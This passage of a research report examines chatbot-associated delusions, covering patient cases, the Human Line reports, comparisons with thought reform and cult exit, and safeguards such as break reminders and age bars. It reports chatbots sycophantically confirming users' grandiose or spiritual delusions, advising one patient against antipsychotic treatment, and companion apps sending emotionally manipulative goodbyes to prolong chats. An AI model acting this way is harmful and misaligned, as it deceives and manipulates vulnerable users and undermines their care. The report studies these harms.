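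Doctors detained him, and he then agreed to take the antipsychotic. His care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT". He also had help with sleep, psychological therapy and no access to recreational drugs. His grandiose ideas faded over two weeks. When he later entered a private unit, his mood was high again and he had little insight into his condition. He again refused the antipsychotic, but he improved over the next few weeks without it and his psychotic symptoms did not return. He stayed off psychedelics and used chatbots less.

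This recovery is hard to attribute to the chatbot ban. Shah and Morrin think the drugs more likely caused the episode, and drug-induced mania can pass once a person stops taking the drugs and sleeps. The ban may still have made treatment easier, since the chatbot had been advising him against treatment.

A Danish student in his twenties improved without first giving up ChatGPT. It had encouraged his beliefs that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe by predicting the stock market. He kept writing to it in hospital, and it kept confirming his ideas. Apart from one sedative injection, he took almost no medication, and he never took the antipsychotic that doctors prescribed when he left. Three weeks later, he had no delusions and knew that he had been psychotic. Seven months after leaving, he was well and working full time. He later admitted that he had still been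 psychotic when he went home but had known what to say to get out, so a study that relied on his answers in hospital would have dated his recovery too early.

Other patients have done worse. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) summarises a report on three autistic chatbot users. One had mania with psychotic features and needed three hospital admissions, and another died by suicide. The paper also cites a study of 38 psychiatric patients in Denmark whose chatbot use may have harmed them. That study has no systematic record of how much these patients used chatbots, so it can't show whether those who stopped did better.

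### The 185 reports

The largest collection of accounts comes from the Human Line Project, a support organisation in Canada that invited people to report harm through an online form. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 95 reports from people describing their own experience and 90 from relatives, partners and friends. Clinicians coded what each report mentioned. They found clear signs of delusions in 102 reports, recovery in eight and continuing symptoms in 30.

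Eight of the 185 reports (about 4%) mentioned recovery, but most mentioned neither recovery nor continued illness. The share who had recovered could therefore be anywhere from 4%, if everyone in those reports was still unwell, to 84%, if they had all recovered. The form for relatives had questions about changes in behaviour, isolation and types of harm, but none about recovery. Morrin and colleagues warn that an outcome nobody mentioned may still have occurred.

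The clinicians also found recovery difficult to identify. Two of them coded each report, and they agreed about recovery 78% of the time. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, because when most reports don't mention something, two people will often agree that it is absent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.35 for recovery, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 66% of reports.

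People also chose whether to fill in the form, which could bias the results in either direction. Someone who recovered quickly may have seen no reason to report anything. Someone who still believed that her chatbot was a god would not have considered that belief harmful, although a relative might have reported it for her. Relatives mentioned a loss of insight more often than people describing themselves did, by 38 percentage points. This may be because the cases they reported were more severe, or because people seldom recognise a delusion while they have it.

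The reports suggest that these episodes can last for months. Among the 84 reports that gave a duration, symptoms typically lasted four months, and in a quarter of them they lasted nine months or more. Any symptoms still continuing when reported would have lasted longer than the figure given. But the symptoms included anxiety, depression and other problems, so the figures don't measure how long delusions lasted, or how long they continued after people stopped using a chatbot.

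To measure a recovery rate, researchers would have to identify people with delusions at the start of a study and contact all of them again on fixed dates. Each time, they would have to ask separately whether each person still held the belief and whether that person still used a chatbot.

### How people came to doubt

First-hand accounts are better evidence of how a belief broke down than of how often this happens. In NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), Allan Brooks says he began to lose certainty because none of the authorities he had warned replied, and that he then took his doubts to Gemini.

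Silence from experts is, on its own, weak evidence against a grand theory, because the person who holds the theory can easily explain it away. ChatGPT had told Brooks that government agencies were watching him, and someone who believes that might take the agencies' silence as a sign of secrecy. In his case, the silence seems to have mattered because it led him to consult a second chatbot, which gave him a reason to think the discovery was impossible.

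Shah and Morrin's patient also gave the same prompt to a second chatbot, which suggested that he speak to a doctor. He says the contrast made him think about the importance of safeguards, but he doesn't describe it as the moment he recovered. A second chatbot is also an unreliable check, since Gemini encouraged Brooks when he first asked it about his theory.

CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* reports that ChatGPT persuaded Micky Small, a screenwriter in Los Angeles, that she would meet Aven, a soulmate she had known in past lives. She went to a beach at sunset on ChatGPT's advice, but nobody came. About a month later, ChatGPT promised the same meeting at a bookstore. She went, and she says her belief ended as she watched the door. Her belief had survived the first missed meeting, so a failed prediction does not always end a belief at once, particularly when the chatbot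 is still there to explain the failure.

Chad Nicholls, an entrepreneur in Ohio, had a similar experience. He spent six months working on what he thought was a new way to teach AI empathy. His software kept failing its tests, but ChatGPT assured him that the project was real when he asked. He began to doubt the project when he saw Brooks on television and recognised what ChatGPT had been telling him. A man whom NPR calls James believed ChatGPT was alive and spent $900 on computer equipment to free it from OpenAI. He had the same reaction as Nicholls when he read a newspaper article about Brooks.

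Other people's stories may work so well because many of these delusions include the idea that the user is special. ChatGPT had told Nicholls that he was uniquely qualified to make his discovery. When he learned that it was telling another man much the same thing, he had reason both to distrust the chatbot and to reject the claim itself. A story about Brooks would do less to change an ordinary false belief, such as the tenant's belief that mould causes her headaches, because a chatbot can flatter many people about their theories and still be right about her flat.

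The Human Line's support group uses this effect on purpose. New members write an introduction and read those of others, and moderators say the similarities help people see what has happened to them. In Harrison Dupré's *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions*, Brooks describes members who are "half in it", go back to their chatbot, return three days later, and may then take a week or ten days to start recognising themselves in the other stories. He and the project's founder, Etienne Brisson, say they have had the most success with people who had already begun to doubt.

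The moderators find scientific delusions easier to break than spiritual ones, because someone can check a formula but not a message from a spirit. Brooks says that some people are "so deep in it that they don't need ChatGPT anymore", because they see their delusion in everything. This would be equivalent to folie communiquée, and it is the most direct suggestion that an AI-associated delusion can continue without the AI. But it is a moderator's impression, and it doesn't establish whether these people had stopped using chatbots or how long their beliefs lasted. Brooks also receives about as many emails from people who insist they were never deluded as from people like Nicholls.

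These accounts are not fully independent. Brooks, James, Small and Nicholls all belong to the Human Line, which also collected the 185 reports. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the chat logs of 19 users, many of them from a support group, and the same research team interviewed many of those users separately. A support group for people recovering from a delusion will mostly contain people who have lost it or are starting to. People who still believe, or who stopped using the chatbot and forgot the matter, have little reason to join.

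### Giving up the belief but not the chatbot

In all four of these accounts, the person began to doubt the delusion while still using the chatbot. The accounts therefore show that a person can lose a delusion without first losing access to its source, but they can't show what effect stopping alone would have had.

Some people keep using chatbots after an AI-associated delusion. In *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people from an online community who said they had been through one. Looking back, participants described their beliefs with phrases such as "I was just wrong." One had turned to activities unrelated to technology. Another said, "I won't stop using chatbots, because I'm too productive with them." One person had asked a chatbot to help analyse the experience.

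How they began using chatbots helps explain that choice. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) summarize the same interviews in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* and report that people often started with practical tasks and moved on to emotional support, role-play or grand joint projects. Quitting chatbots entirely would mean losing the practical help too. Pierre's patient and the 19-year-old both settled on limited use for similar reasons.

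Continued chatbot use might sustain a delusion or bring it back, but nobody has compared people who stopped completely with people who cut down. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret, because the people who feel safe enough to continue may be those who have recovered best.

People can still suffer after they stop believing the delusion. Brooks, who is now in therapy, told NPR that the period after he learned the truth was the most traumatic of his life, and that he felt shame and had suicidal thoughts. James says that every prompt to the chatbot had given him a rush, and that he values the group because its members disagree with him and don't reply at once. The Danish student doubted himself for months after his delusions had gone.

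### Did the chatbot cause the delusion?

Whether stopping should help depends partly on the chatbot's role in the delusion. If the chatbot's agreement produced the delusion and sustains it, stopping should weaken the delusion. If heavy use is a symptom of an illness that was already developing, stopping may change little, and a patient may use the chatbot less because she is already getting better.

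The case that chatbots help cause delusions is strongest where researchers have read the conversations. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, more than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. Pierre and colleagues concluded from their patient's logs that ChatGPT had helped to form her delusion, rather than merely featuring in it as a television might. The Danish student had no personal or family history of mental illness and no drug problem. He is sure he would not have become ill without ChatGPT, and his doctors agree. But he was also under considerable strain, with a thesis to finish and serious illness in the family, and neither he nor his doctors can know what would have happened if he hadn't used it. Simulations in which a flattering chatbot misleads even an ideal reasoner make such an effect plausible, but they don't show that it happened to him.

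The harm might also be partly due to changes OpenAI made in April 2025, when it expanded ChatGPT's memory across chats and released an update that made it excessively agreeable. Among the 86 reports to the Human Line that included a start date for the harm, most of the dates fell between April and September 2025. But that could also be because chatbot use was growing throughout, and because the Human Line began collecting these reports in August 2025, when people would naturally have described recent events.

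However, many patients had other risk factors. The woman who tried to contact her dead brother had depression, took a stimulant and had barely slept, and she described herself as prone to magical thinking. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist at Columbia University, thought the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause, according to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma a woman experienced delusions of communicating with her dead brother*. The 19-year-old already believed he was receiving coded messages before he began spending his evenings with Noah. Delusions have always featured the technology of their time, so the presence of a chatbot in a delusion is weak evidence that the chatbot caused it.

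In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients at a medical centre in Tennessee. They found 28 whose psychosis seemed to have worsened with chatbot use, and judged the chatbot's role in each case.

| Role of the chatbot | Patients |
|---|---|
| Amplified symptoms the patient already had | 18 |
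| Became the subject of the delusion | 6 |
| Set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person | 3 |
| None of these | 1 |

On this evidence, chatbots much more often worsen an illness than start one. But the researchers worked from doctors' notes, not chat logs, and nobody has validated their categories. A doctor who meets a patient after weeks of symptoms can't easily tell whether the illness or the chatbot use came first. The search also covered only people in psychiatric care, so it would have missed someone like Brooks if he had never seen a psychiatrist.

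Seventeen of the 28 were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with three of 17 psychotic patients who had used AI without apparent harm. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people are especially vulnerable early in the illness. The result has two possible explanations: a chatbot might trigger a first episode in a vulnerable person, or someone whose thinking has already begun to change might turn to a chatbot because nobody else will discuss their new ideas at such length.

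What starts a delusion may also differ from what maintains it. A chatbot could set off a delusion that then continues unaided, in which case stopping would come too late. It could also prolong a delusion it had no part in starting, as Noah probably did by discouraging medication. Chatbot use could also contribute through lost sleep. The woman's first episode followed a night of talking to ChatGPT, and the lost sleep may have harmed her as much as anything it wrote. For a patient like her, stopping might help by letting her sleep, even if it did nothing to change her mind.

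A trial could test whether stopping chatbot use helps, even if the cause of the illness is unknown. Doctors could give the usual treatment to heavy chatbot users with a first episode of psychosis, and also help a randomly chosen half stop using chatbots. If delusions eased at the same rate in both groups, the improvement in the published cases probably came from medication, sleep and time.

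## What do people still believe after leaving a high-control group?

Illness and medication make it hard to tell how stopping chatbot use affected people with AI-associated delusions. People who leave high-control groups provide different evidence, because most are not psychotic and many believed the group's teaching for years. A high-control group closely regulates its members' information, relationships and conduct. Some are religious, and many scholars prefer to call those new religious movements. Others are political. The prisons the Chinese government ran in the 1950s worked similarly.

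### Prisoners of thought reform

The Chinese Communists called their programme thought reform, and the American journalist Edward Hunter introduced the English word "brainwashing" for it. They used it mainly on their own citizens but also on Westerners arrested as spies. A Western prisoner often shared a cell with Chinese inmates who were further along in their own reform. These cellmates accused him day and night, sometimes while he was in chains and needed their help to eat. The pressure eased only when he made a confession they considered sincere, which required him to see his past life as a crime against the Chinese people.

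The psychologist Edgar Schein, in *Brainwashing*, estimated that no more than about 50 Westerners went through the full programme. Several thousand United Nations soldiers captured in the Korean War went through a milder version. Many signed petitions or made broadcasts for their captors, but Schein found virtually no ideological conversion among them. According to WNYC's *Symposium on Communist Brainwashing*, another researcher, Albert Biderman, thought that how much they cooperated probably depended more on their situation than on their moral character.

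For *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 25 Western civilians who had been held in Chinese Communist prisons, most of them in Hong Kong soon after their release. Fifteen were openly confused about what they believed, while the others seemed either converted or unmoved. By 1958, three or four years later, he had news of 21 of them and counted one lasting convert. Most of the others had become harsher critics of Communism than before their arrest.

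The figure of one convert in 25 combines people who gave up a new belief with the many who had never fully accepted the teaching, so it doesn't measure how often new beliefs last. In *Coercive Persuasion* (1961), Schein, Schneier and Barker tried to separate the two groups. They interviewed 15 Americans, most of them three to five years after the experience, and described several patterns.

| Prisoner's state on release | What happened afterwards |
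|---|---|
| Had confessed to things he knew were false | Often became much more hostile to Communism |
| Had adopted Communist views that clashed with his other beliefs | Began to re-examine them within a few weeks to a year |
| Had adopted views that partly settled a personal conflict | Swung between gratitude for the experience and horror at it |
| Had adopted views that settled the conflict | Kept the new outlook |

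The last two patterns were very rare, and even the people who showed them had not transferred their basic loyalty to the Chinese Communists. They kept something closer to a moral outlook. They were critical of the American economy and of personal ambition, and some felt uneasy about indulgences such as buying a house. Schein and colleagues point out that their politics were no further left than those of many people who had never been imprisoned in China.

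The table suggests that a new belief lasts if it fits a person's other beliefs and solves a problem for them. But the researchers already knew whose views had lasted when they met these people, years after their release, and could easily have concluded that the lasting views must have fitted better. The subtypes of folie à deux have the same weakness. The researchers did describe differences at the time of release, for example that people whose views lasted relied less on slogans, but nobody has tested whether such signs predict whose views will last.

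### The company people return to

Schein thought the permanence of new attitudes also depended on whether people at home supported them. One of Lifton's cases shows how this might work. A Canadian teacher he calls Jane Darrow came out of more than four years in prison praising her captors and denouncing American "germ warfare". She then talked at length with two friends. One, an older liberal woman, listened without judging and occasionally pointed out an inconsistency in the Communist position. The other had been through the same kind of prison and still believed what he had learned there, and after seeing him Darrow felt guilty about her doubts.

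Darrow spent more time with the older woman and became steadily more critical of the Chinese government over the following years, though she remained more sympathetic to it than most of Lifton's subjects. Her friend may have helped to change her mind, or Darrow may equally have sought out a friend whose views she was already moving towards.

Father Simon, a French Jesuit, was the one lasting convert, and his case doesn't fit the idea that belief needs social support. Three and a half years after his release, he still accepted his captors' political and economic views, although he lived among priests who strongly disagreed with him. He had rejected only the captors' views on religion. A colleague described him as someone who liked to be against things, so the other priests' disagreement may have helped to preserve his beliefs.

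Release changed who the prisoners spent time with, but it also let them read uncensored newspapers again and check what their captors had told them. They therefore experienced withdrawal, disclosure and some rebuttal together. They also no longer had any reason to pretend, so some of the belief that seemed to fade within a year may have been compliance that ended when the threat did.

### What remained after the politics had gone

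People who leave a group can keep its doctrine, the habits of thought it taught, the emotional reactions it produced or the behaviour it required. The former prisoners Lifton studied often lost the doctrine but kept some of the others.

After his imprisonment in China, Mr Kallmann, a German merchant, alternated between condemning Communism and defending what it had achieved there. He also brought the prison's method of criticism and self-criticism home in a programme he called "The Democratic Family", with regular meetings where parents and children were to confess their faults and point out each other's. The children soon began saying they had too much homework to attend. Kallmann had kept the prison's technique but used it to teach what he thought was democracy.

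Father Vechten, a Dutch priest, came to hate Communism more than he did before prison, yet he remained preoccupied with guilt and dreamed that he was back in a Chinese cell. When a colleague blamed his racket for a bad shot at table tennis, Vechten joked that a Chinese prison would teach the man to recognise his own faults. Vechten had been unusually anxious about sin as a young man, so prison strengthened an old tendency. Lifton found lingering fear and guilt throughout the group, but many also said the experience had made them more confident and more sensitive to other people.

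Losing the doctrine could itself be distressing, as learning the truth was for Allan Brooks. Lifton thought that one French doctor came closer to psychosis in Hong Kong after his release than at the worst moments of his imprisonment. In prison he had at least had a role and known clearly what was expected of him.

*Addicted to Hate* (Simi, Blee and colleagues, 2017) draws on interviews with 89 former members of American white supremacist groups about their lives. The interviews took four to eight hours each and produced more than 10,000 pages of transcript (The Society Pages, 2017). Membership had been an all-encompassing identity. After rejecting it, people still had racist thoughts and feelings that they did not want and actively tried to get rid of. Something around them often set off these reactions, which they compared to an addiction. A former member might sincerely believe that races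 are equal and still feel a surge of hatred during an argument with a stranger.

The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's research summary, *Desistance from Right-Wing Extremism*, describes some of these effects as potentially permanent. The interviews can't establish whether they are permanent, because the researchers did not measure the same people's reactions repeatedly over many years. The effects could also have an explanation other than addiction. Someone who was quick to anger before joining would probably still be so after leaving, and might express her anger in the language the group had taught her.

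Some painful emotions may also help people stay away. *Becoming an Ex-Extremist* (DeMichele, Simi and Blee, 2025) links shame, embarrassment and guilt to the effort to become a different person, based on interviews with 47 former members of violent American groups. Many interviewees also described mistreatment in childhood, so these feelings may have had sources other than the group.

### Leaving an ordinary religion

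Ordinary churches are usually not high-control groups, but far more people leave them, so researchers can study larger samples. *Religious residue*, by the psychologist Daryl Van Tongeren and colleagues, compared religious, formerly religious and never-religious people using nationally representative samples from the United States, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Hong Kong. The John Templeton Foundation's *Here's How Religion Imprints Us Even When We Walk Away* describes the formerly religious as occupying a "psychological middle ground" between the other two groups in their moral attitudes, values and behaviour.

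DeWall and Van Tongeren found similar results for shopping in *No Longer Religious, but Still Spending Money Religiously*. Across three studies with 2,214 participants, people who had given up religion still had a stronger preference for religious products than people who had never been religious. Van Tongeren, Brady and colleagues (2024) report in *To Hell With the Devil* that some negative religious beliefs also persist.

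A middle position does not prove that religion had a lasting effect, because people who leave a church may have been less devout than those who stay, and may have been in the middle all along. Following the same people before and after they leave is more informative, and the team found that people who lost their religion often kept volunteering. But the science writer Emma Young points out that being a volunteer can be part of a person's identity in its own right. A volunteer may have started because of her church and continued because she enjoyed the work and had made friends there. Her volunteering would then have outlasted her belief because she had a new reason for it, much as the firefighter students kept their theory because they had their own explanation for it.

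None of these studies measured doctrine, habits, emotions and behaviour in the same people at fixed intervals, so nobody can say how fast each one fades. The order in which they fade may also differ between people. The prisoners usually lost the political doctrine first, while people who had chosen to join a group often kept its doctrine.

### People who joined by choice

In the 1970s, critics accused the Unification Church, a new religious movement founded in South Korea by Sun Myung Moon, of deceiving recruits and wearing down their judgement at residential workshops. The sociologist Eileen Barker followed just over a thousand people who attended such workshops in the London area in 1979. About nine in ten never joined as full-time members, and more than half of those who did had left within two years, when only around 4% of the original group were still members.

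*Unification Church ("Moonie") dropouts* (1983) reports the psychiatrist Marc Galanter's survey of 66 people who had left the church in the United States. About a third reported serious emotional problems after leaving. When surveyed, an average of 3.8 years after leaving, the former members seemed to have settled into stable lives. Yet most still showed what Galanter called a "notable fidelity" to the church and its beliefs.

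(*Cult-Induced Psychopathology* treats the 3.8 years as the average length of the emotional problems. It is the average time since people had left, and the problems may have been much shorter.)

Galanter's result contrasts sharply with the prisoners' rejection of Communism. One likely reason is that nobody had imprisoned the people Galanter surveyed, so they had less to resent. Religious claims are also harder to check than claims about germ warfare. And a person can leave a demanding group because she is exhausted, wants to marry someone outside it or dislikes a local leader, without deciding that its theology is false. But the survey can't show how much belief people lost, because Galanter did not measure their beliefs on the day they left. Loyalty to a sect may also partly reflect affection for friends still in it.

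The sociologist Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had voluntarily left the Unification Church, the Hare Krishna movement or the Children of God. About two-thirds said they felt wiser for the experience, and fewer than one in ten said they had been duped or brainwashed. Many had begun to drift away when their isolation from outsiders broke down, when a close relationship competed with the group, or when leaders failed to follow their own teaching. Their doubts had usually begun while they were still members, just as Brooks and several others came to doubt their chatbots while still using them.

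A person who feels wiser may have kept some of the doctrine or none of it. The feeling does suggest that most of these people did not see their years in the group as forced on them.

### How people leave and what they say about it

Other former members described the same groups very differently. In the 1970s and 1980s, some parents hired deprogrammers, who confined members, sometimes after abducting them, and argued against the group until they renounced it. Deprogramming combined withdrawal, disclosure and rebuttal with force. In Galanter's survey, deprogrammed people viewed the church more negatively than others did, and had themselves coerced other members into leaving.

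This may not show that answering a group's claims removes beliefs that people keep if they simply leave, because a survey of former members includes only the deprogrammings that worked. In David Bromley's study of several hundred attempts to deprogram Unification Church members, about a third failed. Those members usually went back to the church, so a survey of former members would miss them. Even if deprogramming changed nobody's beliefs and only drove out members who already had doubts, those who left would still be more critical than those who returned.

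The people former members spend time with after leaving also affect how they see their old group. Trudy Solomon surveyed 100 former members of the Unification Church and found that those with more contact with organisations opposed to cults were more likely to explain their membership as brainwashing. James Lewis studied 154 former members of several groups, of whom 89 had received no counselling about leaving, 29 had chosen to have it and 36 had been forcibly deprogrammed. Those who had been deprogrammed were the most hostile to their old group, and those who had received no counselling were the least. Lewis and Bromley also found that roughly one in ten of those without counselling reported nightmares, compared with more than four in ten both of those who had chosen counselling and of those who had been deprogrammed.

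Lewis and Bromley concluded that much of the distress clinicians attributed to the groups might have come from the way people left. Being abducted by strangers on their parents' instructions could give people nightmares, but it can't explain the nightmares of those who chose counselling, perhaps because they were already suffering. Parents may also have been most willing to pay for deprogramming when their child seemed to be in the most trouble. The surveys show that how people left correlates with their later accounts, but not how much each influences the other.

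Favorable accounts can be biased too, not just angry ones. Someone who left on her own has a reason to describe the group as a phase she learned from, because otherwise she would have to admit that she wasted years. Memories of the experience can also become more flattering over time. One of Lifton's subjects, an elderly bishop who had made a confession in prison, later told another former prisoner that he had not confessed anything.

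These biases prolonged the dispute about brainwashing for decades. Clinicians such as the psychologist Margaret Singer treated distressed former members and argued that some groups use deception and social pressure to undermine a recruit's judgement. Sociologists such as Barker replied that a method that failed on nine people in ten could hardly be irresistible. In 1987 a board of the American Psychological Association declined to endorse a report by a task force Singer chaired. The board criticised the report's scientific rigour and said it did not have enough information to take its own position.

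The two sides had mostly met different people. Clinicians saw those who came for help, while Barker counted everyone who came to a workshop, including the majority who didn't join. The strongest version of the brainwashing theory, that the right technique can convert almost anyone, is very hard to reconcile with the evidence. Even years in a Chinese prison rarely produced a lasting convert. Benjamin Zablocki, another sociologist, argued for a weaker and more plausible version, in which brainwashing explains how groups keep committed members, by making the thought of leaving unbearable, but not how they recruit them. Barker's low joining rate doesn't refute this, because we can learn little from it about the few who stayed for many years.

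### When a prophecy fails

A famous case once seemed to show that members can believe more strongly after events have proved them wrong. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, who led a small American group, predicted a catastrophic flood and promised her followers that flying saucers would rescue them. Neither arrived. According to *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger and two colleagues, the group then became more committed and began to seek converts. The book became a standard illustration of Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance.

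Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, argues from newly unsealed archives that Martin instead took back her claims, the group dissolved and its attempts to win converts ceased. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* reports that Kelly also used newspapers and magazines of the period and traced what became of the members.

If Kelly is right, this group's belief did not survive the failure of its prophecy, but other such beliefs have. Some followers of William Miller, who had expected Christ to return in 1844, concluded that the date marked an event in heaven and went on to found the Seventh-day Adventist Church. They had stayed together and found an explanation for the failure. In Kelly's account, Martin's followers lost both each other's company and an explanation, because the source of the prophecy withdrew it. Brooks also stopped believing when ChatGPT conceded that his work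 was false.

### How far the comparison with chatbots holds

A heavy chatbot user and a new member of a sect can have similar experiences. Both may spend less time with people who would disagree with them. Groups such as the Unification Church were known for "love bombing", or showering newcomers with affection and praise, and sycophantic chatbots praise their users' ideas. A sect or a chatbot may also give a person a mission. Members of the Unification Church thought they were helping to save the world, and Brooks thought he had to warn governments that their encryption was about to fail.

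These similarities help explain how a person might come to believe something, but whether she still believes it after she stops depends more on the differences. The first difference is how much she loses by leaving. Someone who leaves a sect may lose her friends, home and work in a single day, so many members stay until their doubts are serious. As a result, studies of former members mostly cover people whose belief had already weakened. A chatbot user can stop with her belief intact because she is busy or her subscription has run out. Intact beliefs could therefore be more common among people who stop using a chatbot than among people who leave a group.

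A former user also has no fellow believers to help sustain the belief. A former member of the Unification Church can visit old friends who still believe and reread its scripture, the *Divine Principle*, but nobody else believed in chronoarithmics as Brooks did. However, the lack of published criticism makes a private theory easier to keep believing. A person with doubts about a well-known sect can find detailed criticism of its teaching and the stories of others who left, while someone with doubts about her own theory may find nothing about it except the chats in which she developed it.

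Nobody forces users to believe a chatbot's claims, so the prisoners' experience may be a poor guide to how quickly a user's belief will fade. The prisoners probably gave some of their agreement under threat and dropped it once they were released. A user has no reason to fake agreement with a chatbot, so her stated beliefs are more likely to be sincere. She also has less cause for the resentment that turned many prisoners against Communism, although some people do feel betrayed when they learn that a chatbot misled them.

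Going home changed almost everything around a released prisoner, including the language people spoke and the newspapers he could read. A chatbot user has usually been at home all along, so when she stops, her family, job and sources of news stay the same, and she may have no new reason to reconsider her beliefs. If the people around her could not change her mind while she was using the chatbot, they may need to try something different afterwards, though persuading her may be easier once the chatbot no longer answers each of their objections.

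Chatbot users are also usually much less separated from the source of their beliefs than the people in the prison studies were. China had expelled Lifton's subjects, and most could not have returned. A chatbot user can reopen the conversation in seconds, and the chatbot may have her theory saved in its memory.

For these reasons, none of the rates, including Lifton's one convert in 25 and the 4% who stayed in the Unification Church, can be used to estimate how many chatbot users will keep a false belief. The finding that the people someone spends time with afterward affect whether a belief lasts is more likely to apply, because it doesn't depend on threats or on leaving being difficult. It appears among Lifton's prisoners, in the surveys of former sect members and among the women from Bennington College. A user who stops talking to a chatbot but then talks mostly to people who share her theory,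 or to another chatbot that praises it, still has support for her belief.

The warning about former members' accounts also applies to the evidence about AI-associated delusions. Many of the best-known accounts come from one support group, whose members may have learned a common way of explaining what happened, as former members who joined anti-cult networks seem to have done. Someone who recovered alone might describe the same kind of episode as a foolish enthusiasm. Chat logs often survive, which gives researchers an advantage over those who studied sects. They can check what the chatbot wrote, but the logs can't show what the user believed after the conversation ended.

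Fears and habits are less certain to outlast a belief formed with a chatbot. The strongest examples come from people who spent years in prison or in violent groups, so the effect may be much weaker after a few months of chatbot conversations. But it doesn't seem to require coercion, since people who left ordinary churches show a milder form of it. A former user might stop believing she has discovered a secret code but keep looking for hidden patterns. If researchers later asked her only whether she still believed in the code, they would record a full recovery and miss the habit.

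## Which safeguards interrupt or end conversations, and what have they been shown to do?

Interruption safeguards make it harder, sometimes only slightly, to keep using a chatbot that is otherwise always available. Companies and lawmakers have introduced most of them since 2025 to curb overuse, protect minors or prevent violence, and seldom to address false beliefs.

| Measure | What triggers it | Can the user carry on at once? | What carries over |
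|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT break reminder | A long session (OpenAI's announcement gives no length) | Yes, with one click | The whole conversation |
| Reminder under California law | Every three hours, for users the operator knows are minors | Yes | The whole conversation |
| Reminder under New York law | The start of a conversation, then every three hours, for all users | Yes | The whole conversation |
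| Reminder in China's 2025 draft rules | Two hours of continuous use | Yes | The whole conversation |
| ChatGPT quiet hours | Times that a parent sets for a linked teen account | Not on that account | Chats, and memory unless a parent turns it off |
| Character.AI age bar | The user is under 18 | No | No open-ended chat remains |
| Claude ends a chat | Persistent abuse or harmful requests, or the user asks | Yes, in a new chat or from an earlier message | Earlier messages, if the user edits one of them |
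| ChatGPT ends a chat | Signs that the user is fixating on violence | Apparently, until OpenAI pauses the account | Short summaries of warning signs |
| ChatGPT switches models | A sensitive message | Yes, in the same chat | The whole conversation |
| A company retires a model | A date the company sets | Yes, with a newer model | Saved chats and memories |

### Reminders to take a break

OpenAI introduced break reminders in August 2025. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) shows a pop-up that asks whether this is a good time for a break, with buttons labelled "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Users have to click or tap through it to continue, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT will now remind you to take breaks, following mental health concerns*. Teenagers who spend a long time in ChatGPT now get these reminders more often, according to OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access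 to safe AI* (2026).

The reminder depends on how long the session has lasted, whatever the subject. Allan Brooks's conversations took place before it existed. If it had existed, he would probably have seen it often, because he averaged 14 hours a day, but it would have given him no reason to doubt his mathematics. A programmer working long hours to meet a deadline would also have seen it often.

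Under the version of California's SB 243 in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, a companion chatbot operator that knows a user is a minor must suggest a break at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. The same notice must tell the minor that the chatbot is not human, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. For adults, the law requires a notice only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, and that notice need not mention a break.

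New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025, covers adults as well. At the start of a conversation, operators must tell users that they are not talking to a human, though they need not do this more than once a day. They must repeat the notice every three hours if the conversation continues, but they do not have to suggest a break.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that would require human-like AI services to show a pop-up asking users to pause after two hours of continuous use. Companion services would also have to provide an easy way to exit and could not obstruct users who want to leave. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that popular companion apps answered more than a third of goodbyes with an emotionally manipulative message, such as one that made the user feel guilty, and that these messages kept people chatting.

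The notices required in California and New York interrupt the conversation and disclose that the chatbot is an AI, but the disclosure is weak. Nearly everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's policy experiment already knew they were talking to an AI, and a label saying so did not reduce persuasion. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have argued that repeated reminders could even hurt lonely users, who already know their companion is not human and may feel worse when told again. Their concern is reasonable, but it also needs testing.

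Psychiatrists recommend break reminders but don't claim to know that they work. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose that platforms detect very intensive use and prompt users to take breaks and sleep. They also call for research to test ways of preventing AI-associated delusions.

The California law requires operators to file annual reports starting July 1, 2027, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes reports about safety protocols and the number of times an operator referred users to crisis services. These reports probably won't help answer this question, because a count of referrals doesn't measure whether a reminder led anyone to take a break, let alone reconsider a belief.

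A 2021 meta-analysis of similar messages in gambling, by Bjørseth and colleagues, found that pop-ups had moderate effects on how people gambled and what they believed about gambling. Many pop-ups gave information, such as the true odds, or prompted gamblers to think about their spending, so the result is better evidence for an interruption that gives relevant information than for one that only suggests a break.

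### Time limits and age bars

Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, has one of the strictest limits. After several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, the company announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by November 25. Fortune (2025) reports that the company limited these chats to two hours a day until then and planned to lower the limit gradually. The company also said it was building other activities for teenagers, such as making videos and stories with the characters. A teenager who thought of a character as a friend would lose their conversations but might still see the character.

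An age limit works only if the company can tell who is under 18. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) describes questions about how Character.AI would verify ages. A teenager who passes for an adult keeps full access, and one who is blocked can try another company's chatbot.

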